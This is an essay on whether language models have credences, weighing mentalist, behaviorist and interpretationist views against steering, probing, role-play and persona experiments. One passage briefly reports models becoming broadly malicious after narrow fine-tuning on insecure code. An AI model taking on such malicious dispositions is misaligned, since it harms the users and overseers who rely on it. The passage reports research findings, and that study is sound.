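Mentalists hold that a credence is a real mental state that combines with a person's goals to cause what the person does. Behaviorists hold that it is only a summary of the person's choices. For them, someone is 75% confident of rain if they choose as if rain had a probability of 0.75, whatever is going on in their head. Interpretationists don't require a particular inner mechanism either, but they consider everything a system does, including what it says. They hold that a system has whichever beliefs and desires make the most sense of its behavior, if those beliefs and desires predict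 it well enough.

Under mentalism, a language model has a credence only if it has an internal state that concerns a proposition, comes in degrees and helps to produce the model's behavior. The state need not resemble anything in a brain. Keeling and Street read researchers' attributions as mentalist claims, and note that such claims make sense only if different physical materials can support the same mental state. The simplest way to allow for this is to define a credence by the role it plays in a system and to hold that computation can fill that role. This view of credences does not imply that models are conscious.

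Behaviorism requires consistent preferences. Under Savage's axioms, a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If two bets pay the same whenever it rains, the size of that payment must not affect which bet the model prefers. Savage's theorem doesn't cover preferences that almost obey the axioms. Strictly speaking, a model would therefore have no credences, like most people, if it took a bet under one description and refused it under another.

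Interpretationism allows for such lapses if the overall pattern is predictable. Smolin and Wilder tested this directly by inferring a hidden degree of belief from models' answers and using it to predict their choices. A single number can encode almost any behavior if the rule linking it to behavior is flexible enough, so they allowed only simple rules, under which a higher degree of belief always makes the relevant action more likely. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible rules, did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, rules learned from two of the three domains also predicted choices in the third, even when the decision was posed in a way the rules had not covered. Ren and colleagues likewise found that larger models' neutral answers passed consistency checks more often.

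Suppose an engineer listed every possible conversation with a chatbot in a table, giving the chatbot the replies of a sensible person with a credence of 0.75 in Fincher. A program that looked up its replies in this table would bet, hedge and answer follow-up questions as that person would. On a purely behavioral view, the program has that credence. A mentalist would say it doesn't, because it contains only a list of replies and no state of confidence that produces them. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

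### The argument from explanation

Keeling and Street consider two arguments that models have credences in the mentalist sense. One is that models produce statements about their own confidence. They set this aside because a model trained to imitate human language would produce such statements whether or not it had any confidence. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine such debunking arguments more generally. They use "inflationists" for people who think at least some everyday attributions of mental states to models are warranted, and "deflationists" for their opponents.

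The more promising argument is an inference to the best explanation. A language model can move through a simulated environment using text commands such as "move left", and then describe the layout. Perhaps the best explanation is that it has internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about where things are. Philosophers of science argue for the existence of electrons in a similar way, saying that the success of theories that mention electrons would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed.

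Keeling and Street think this inference is premature, because the model might instead be using statistical patterns in language to predict the right words. But both explanations could be true. Ren and colleagues cite Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which maintains an internal representation of the board. Representing the board may be how it registers the patterns in the moves. A critic who wants to rule out beliefs therefore has to show that a model predicts words without such representations, not merely that it uses statistics.

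Evidence that a model represents a board or a room does not show that it has credences. Keeling and Street accept that probes can recover information about truth from a model's activations, but they give two reasons why this information may not amount to a credence. One is that it may not belong to a belief at all. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions, a probe could use their strength to predict truth. Supposition is a less exotic possibility. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, counts intention and supposition among the important attitudes to propositions, alongside belief and desire. A lawyer who supposes for the sake of argument that a witness is honest represents the witness as honest without believing it.

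Even if a model has beliefs, they might not come in degrees. The model could mark each claim as true, false or undecided, with nothing that corresponds to being 75% sure. A probe would still output numbers between 0 and 1, because its designers built it to. Keeling and Street conclude that credences are at best a plausible explanation of what models can do, and that the evidence is inconclusive. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine models' internal representations and dispositions to act, and also find the data inconclusive.

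### What later experiments add

Most of the evidence on whether a model's internal states cause its behavior comes from experiments since 2024. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma declined to answer by steering its activations, which shows that something in those activations affects its behavior and doesn't merely correlate with it. They also traced Gemma's confidence ratings to stored activations, which is further evidence of a causal role.

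It is less clear that a single state is responsible. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, output probabilities and reported confidence each helped predict, independently of the other, whether the model would decline to answer. That would happen if two different states influenced the choice, but also if both readings were noisy measures of one credence, because each would carry some information that the other had lost.

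Probes now seem less likely to be detecting desires. Models steered towards disbelieving their own answers retracted them more often and seemed to check them. Doubt explains both effects, but a weaker desire for the answer to be true would give a model no obvious reason to check it.

Evidence that the state comes in degrees is harder to get. Steering Gemma more strongly changed the share of questions it declined, but that share could change smoothly even if the model's attitude to each question were all or nothing. This would happen if the attitude switched at a different steering strength for each question.

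Smolin and Wilder collected more informative data by telling models to act only if a probability was above 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%. These thresholds allow five patterns of behavior, from acting at all of them to acting at none. A model that could only believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment would show at most three. The strongest models' choices fitted a finer scale than those three attitudes and came close to the thresholds in the instructions.

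However, a model might follow such thresholds using only full beliefs about frequencies. It could fully believe that 15% of similar patients have kidney disease and compare 15% with the threshold. The strongest models' choices were also highly predictable in the game of Werewolf, where this explanation is less plausible because a model is unlikely to know how often a player who has made a particular set of statements turns out to be the enemy. A further test would be to apply the same thresholds to settled facts, such as who directed a film.

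### Does a text predictor aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different doubt, which would remain even if a model had graded states that influenced its behavior. They are willing to grant that models represent the world, but ask whether any of the representations are beliefs. Knowing something involves believing it, so if ChatGPT knows that Paris is the capital of France, it also believes it. But they argue that learning this fact from ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT knows it, because we can learn from things that know nothing. For example, a hiker can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed.

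A false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who wrongly believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, even if the belief makes them a more confident cook, but someone who only imagines it is not. Philosophers express this by saying that belief aims at truth. In pretraining, an internal state works as it should if it helps the model assign the right probabilities to the next token. A simple but false picture of the world would therefore not be defective if it predicted the text better than a true one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that purely pretrained models generally have no beliefs, however accurate their internal picture of the world may be.

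Levinstein and Herrmann's work suggests the reply that tracking the truth may help a model predict text. A model that has to predict weather reports, exam answers and film databases could benefit from representing how things are. Hofweber and colleagues accept that truth is likely to help but insist that it is only a means to prediction, so a representation is not defective merely because it is false.

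That answer seems too strong, because it would also count against humans having beliefs. Evolution favored true beliefs because they helped people survive and reproduce. A heart's function is to pump blood, even though evolution favored pumping only because it kept animals alive. If training preserved a state because it tracked the truth, tracking the truth could likewise be that state's function.

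This reply applies only to states whose accuracy explains their usefulness. Representing popular errors also helps a base model predict text, so some of its states might aim at truth while others aim at popular opinion. Which states aim at truth is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ by subject.

Hofweber and colleagues think that post-training can turn representations into beliefs. If people reward truthful answers, training selects internal states because they contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Connecting a model to a camera or pretraining it on text chosen because it is true could have the same effect. Pretraining on text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because truth would not be part of the model's purpose.

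They acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe is true, whether or not it is. Mathematics problems with checkable answers tie the reward more closely to the truth. But the reward depends on the model's answers to those problems, so it gives a new function only to states that help produce those answers. Training a model on mathematics therefore does not obviously give it beliefs about other subjects, such as who directed a film.

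The computer scientist Murray Shanahan also thinks a system's connection to the world matters. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of asking whether a pot is full of water. A simple chatbot can't go and look, so it can't fully take part in the human practice of checking whether claims are true. Shanahan thinks we can gradually become less cautious about using the word "belief" as systems gain image input, cameras and robot bodies. He presents this as advice about language, not as a theory of what belief is.

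### Whose credence is it?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a film critic writing in 1935, then asks who directed *Fight Club*, which came out in 1999. The critic has never heard of the film, but the assistant playing the critic may be almost certain that David Fincher directed it. Although the same network produces the words of both, a confidence report given in character is at most evidence of the critic's confidence.

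*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes thinking of a chatbot's behavior as role-play, so that people can use familiar words such as "knows" and "thinks" of the character without attributing human characteristics to the model. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the underlying model as a simulator that generates many possible characters "in superposition". At any point, the conversation so far is compatible with various speakers, and the model's probabilities reflect all of them.

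This makes it harder to interpret an output probability. Suppose a base model's probabilities reflect an 80% chance that the speaker is an expert, who would say "yes" to Fincher 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that the speaker is a joker, who would say "yes" 10% of the time. The probability of "yes" is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

This 0.78 is neither character's credence. It may not be the network's either, because the network might represent with certainty that Fincher is the director and be uncertain only about who is speaking. Post-training reduces this problem by making the assistant by far the most likely speaker.

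Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for what has a model's mental states. One is the model itself, meaning the network with its particular weights. Another is a single run of the model through one conversation, which they call a virtual instance. A third is a persona, the relatively stable character that the model adopts. Chalmers objects to the first candidate partly because a model behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits all of its behavior.

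Evidence is mixed on whether playing a character changes a model's internal representations of truth. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which the direction that separates true from false claims in a model's activations depended on the persona, but also a study in which models convincingly played historical figures while their representations of truth stayed largely intact. Those representations changed more in models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. On this account, the 1935 critic is probably a shallow role, and the assistant would keep its credence in Fincher while playing it. Fine-tuning that changes the persona could change that credence.

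A credence also has to last long enough to influence later behavior. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a chatbot lasts that long, because he sees little connection between one run of the network and the next beyond the transcript and similar weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also uses activations stored for earlier tokens when it produces each new one. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first 100, it has 64,000 such links to the earlier text (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

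In a preliminary experiment, they edited these stored activations in a conversation where the model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as if it were conscious, without changing the text of the conversation. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the edited ones. Some of what makes up a character is therefore stored outside the transcript. Gemma's stored assessment of its own answer seems to be a similar case that concerns confidence.

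A credence may belong to a network, to each of its separate conversations, or to both. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, a model's reports helped to predict its decisions even when the two followed different chains of reasoning, though usually less than when they followed the same chain. That is what one would expect if conversations start from shared information and then diverge. Philosophers similarly distinguish between beliefs a person holds even while asleep and those the person has in mind at a given moment. A network's weights might hold something like the first kind of belief, and a conversation something like the second.

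### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" to discuss such questions without first settling what belief is. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a system that believes *p*, given an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Chalmers uses this condition, which interpretationists treat as a theory of belief, only to define the new term, so someone who rejects interpretationism can still accept that models have quasi-beliefs. The term doesn't imply that models lack real beliefs.

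He attributes quasi-beliefs to a "thread", the series of runs that continue one conversation, each taking over its history from the last. A thread can continue through a switch between models, as when a chatbot service sends harder questions to a different network. The thread's quasi-credence in Fincher might then jump from 0.7 to 0.95 even though no one had offered any evidence. Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds in such a conversation, one for each model, so there would be two credences and neither would have to change.

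Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers calls them "cheap" and says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map is interpretable as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space. Congdon objects that the term does little to distinguish language models from much simpler systems. He also argues that if an instruction to play a villain can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, they are really predictions of what such a character would say.

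Chalmers thinks that a core of consistent behavior is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model's behavior in some domains is too inconsistent to support any. A model that reverses its claims when playing a villain isn't a decisive objection, since an actor's lines also reverse when the actor changes parts. The objection depends on whether the model's behavior outside the role stays the same, which tests like MASK can check.

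The idea extends to degrees, so that a model would have a quasi-credence of 0.75 if it behaved like something that was 75% confident. This would suit an engineer who only wants to predict what a model will do. But researchers couldn't use it to decide which technique to trust when a model outputs "95%" and then passes on a question that anyone with a credence above two-thirds should answer. An appropriate scheme of interpretation would need a rule for weighing the report against the choice.

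### What unstable readings might mean

If careful measurements of a model's credence that Fincher directed the film keep giving different values between 0.6 and 0.8, the model might have a single credence of about 0.7, with noisy measurements. But some philosophers think a person's confidence can be imprecise, so that a range describes it better than any one number. On a common version of this view, someone whose credence covers the range from 0.6 to 0.8 should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Fincher directed the film, and should sell it for 80 cents or more. Between those prices, they may refuse to do either.

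A researcher could try to distinguish the two possibilities by repeatedly offering the model a choice between the ticket and a lottery with a known chance of winning $1. If the model has a credence of 0.7 and its choices are somewhat noisy, it should choose the lottery noticeably more often as the chance of winning rises from 65% to 75%. If its credence is imprecise, that change gives it no reason to switch, so its choices might stay much the same until the chance approaches 80%.

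A range would be a poor description of a model's credence if the readings varied predictably. P(True), for example, tends to be higher when an answer appears to be the assistant's own, and a range covering the readings with and without that appearance would hide the pattern. Either the format biases the measurement, or the model has a different credence in each context. The second explanation is more plausible when the contexts contain different evidence or reasoning. If a model can already see a question about who directed a film, moving the proposed answer from the user's turn to the assistant's gives it little new evidence about who the director was.

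Some models might have only comparative confidence, meaning that they rank one claim as more likely than another without assigning a number to either. Smolin and Wilder suggest something close to this for the weaker models, whose choices followed their inferred degree of belief but also depended on the framing. Those models may have had a usable ordering of the cases but no stable numerical scale.

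The case that a model has no credences is strongest when irrelevant features affect its measured confidence more than the content of the claim does. Kim and Kang's small open models came close to this. Their stated confidence depended on the form of a correct answer and was nearly the same for a correct answer as for a plausible wrong one. But the problem may be in how the models report their confidence, and other measurements of the same models could be more consistent.

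A real credence can also be easy to change. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief *P* by comparing it with every other statement *x* that the model does not disbelieve:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } cr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

Here *t* is the lowest probability that their probe gives to anything it classes as believed. If a belief's probability stays above *t* given 88 of 100 other statements, its stability is 0.88. Typical stability was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. In a typical model, a belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

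Two credences of 0.9 can differ in how firmly a model holds them. Low stability can reflect open-mindedness, but it can also reflect an error. Most facts about where one city is have no bearing on where another is, so if a model appears to give up a belief about Oslo because of a statement about Lima, either the model is making a mistake or the probe is measuring its belief incorrectly.

People's judgments are unstable too. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. About 85% of one group of students said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. No coherent set of credences allows this, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

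Human lapses of this kind are a reason not to treat incoherence alone as proof that a model has no credences, but they don't show that models are as consistent as people. Smolin and Wilder mention human inconsistency only in passing and did not give their 16 prompts to people. Apart from their mistake, the students also showed a great deal of orderly behavior, presumably carrying umbrellas when rain looked likely and studying harder for exams they expected to fail. The strongest models now show a comparable core of orderly behavior on questions about patients, experiments and hidden enemies, while the weakest models in the same tests show much less.
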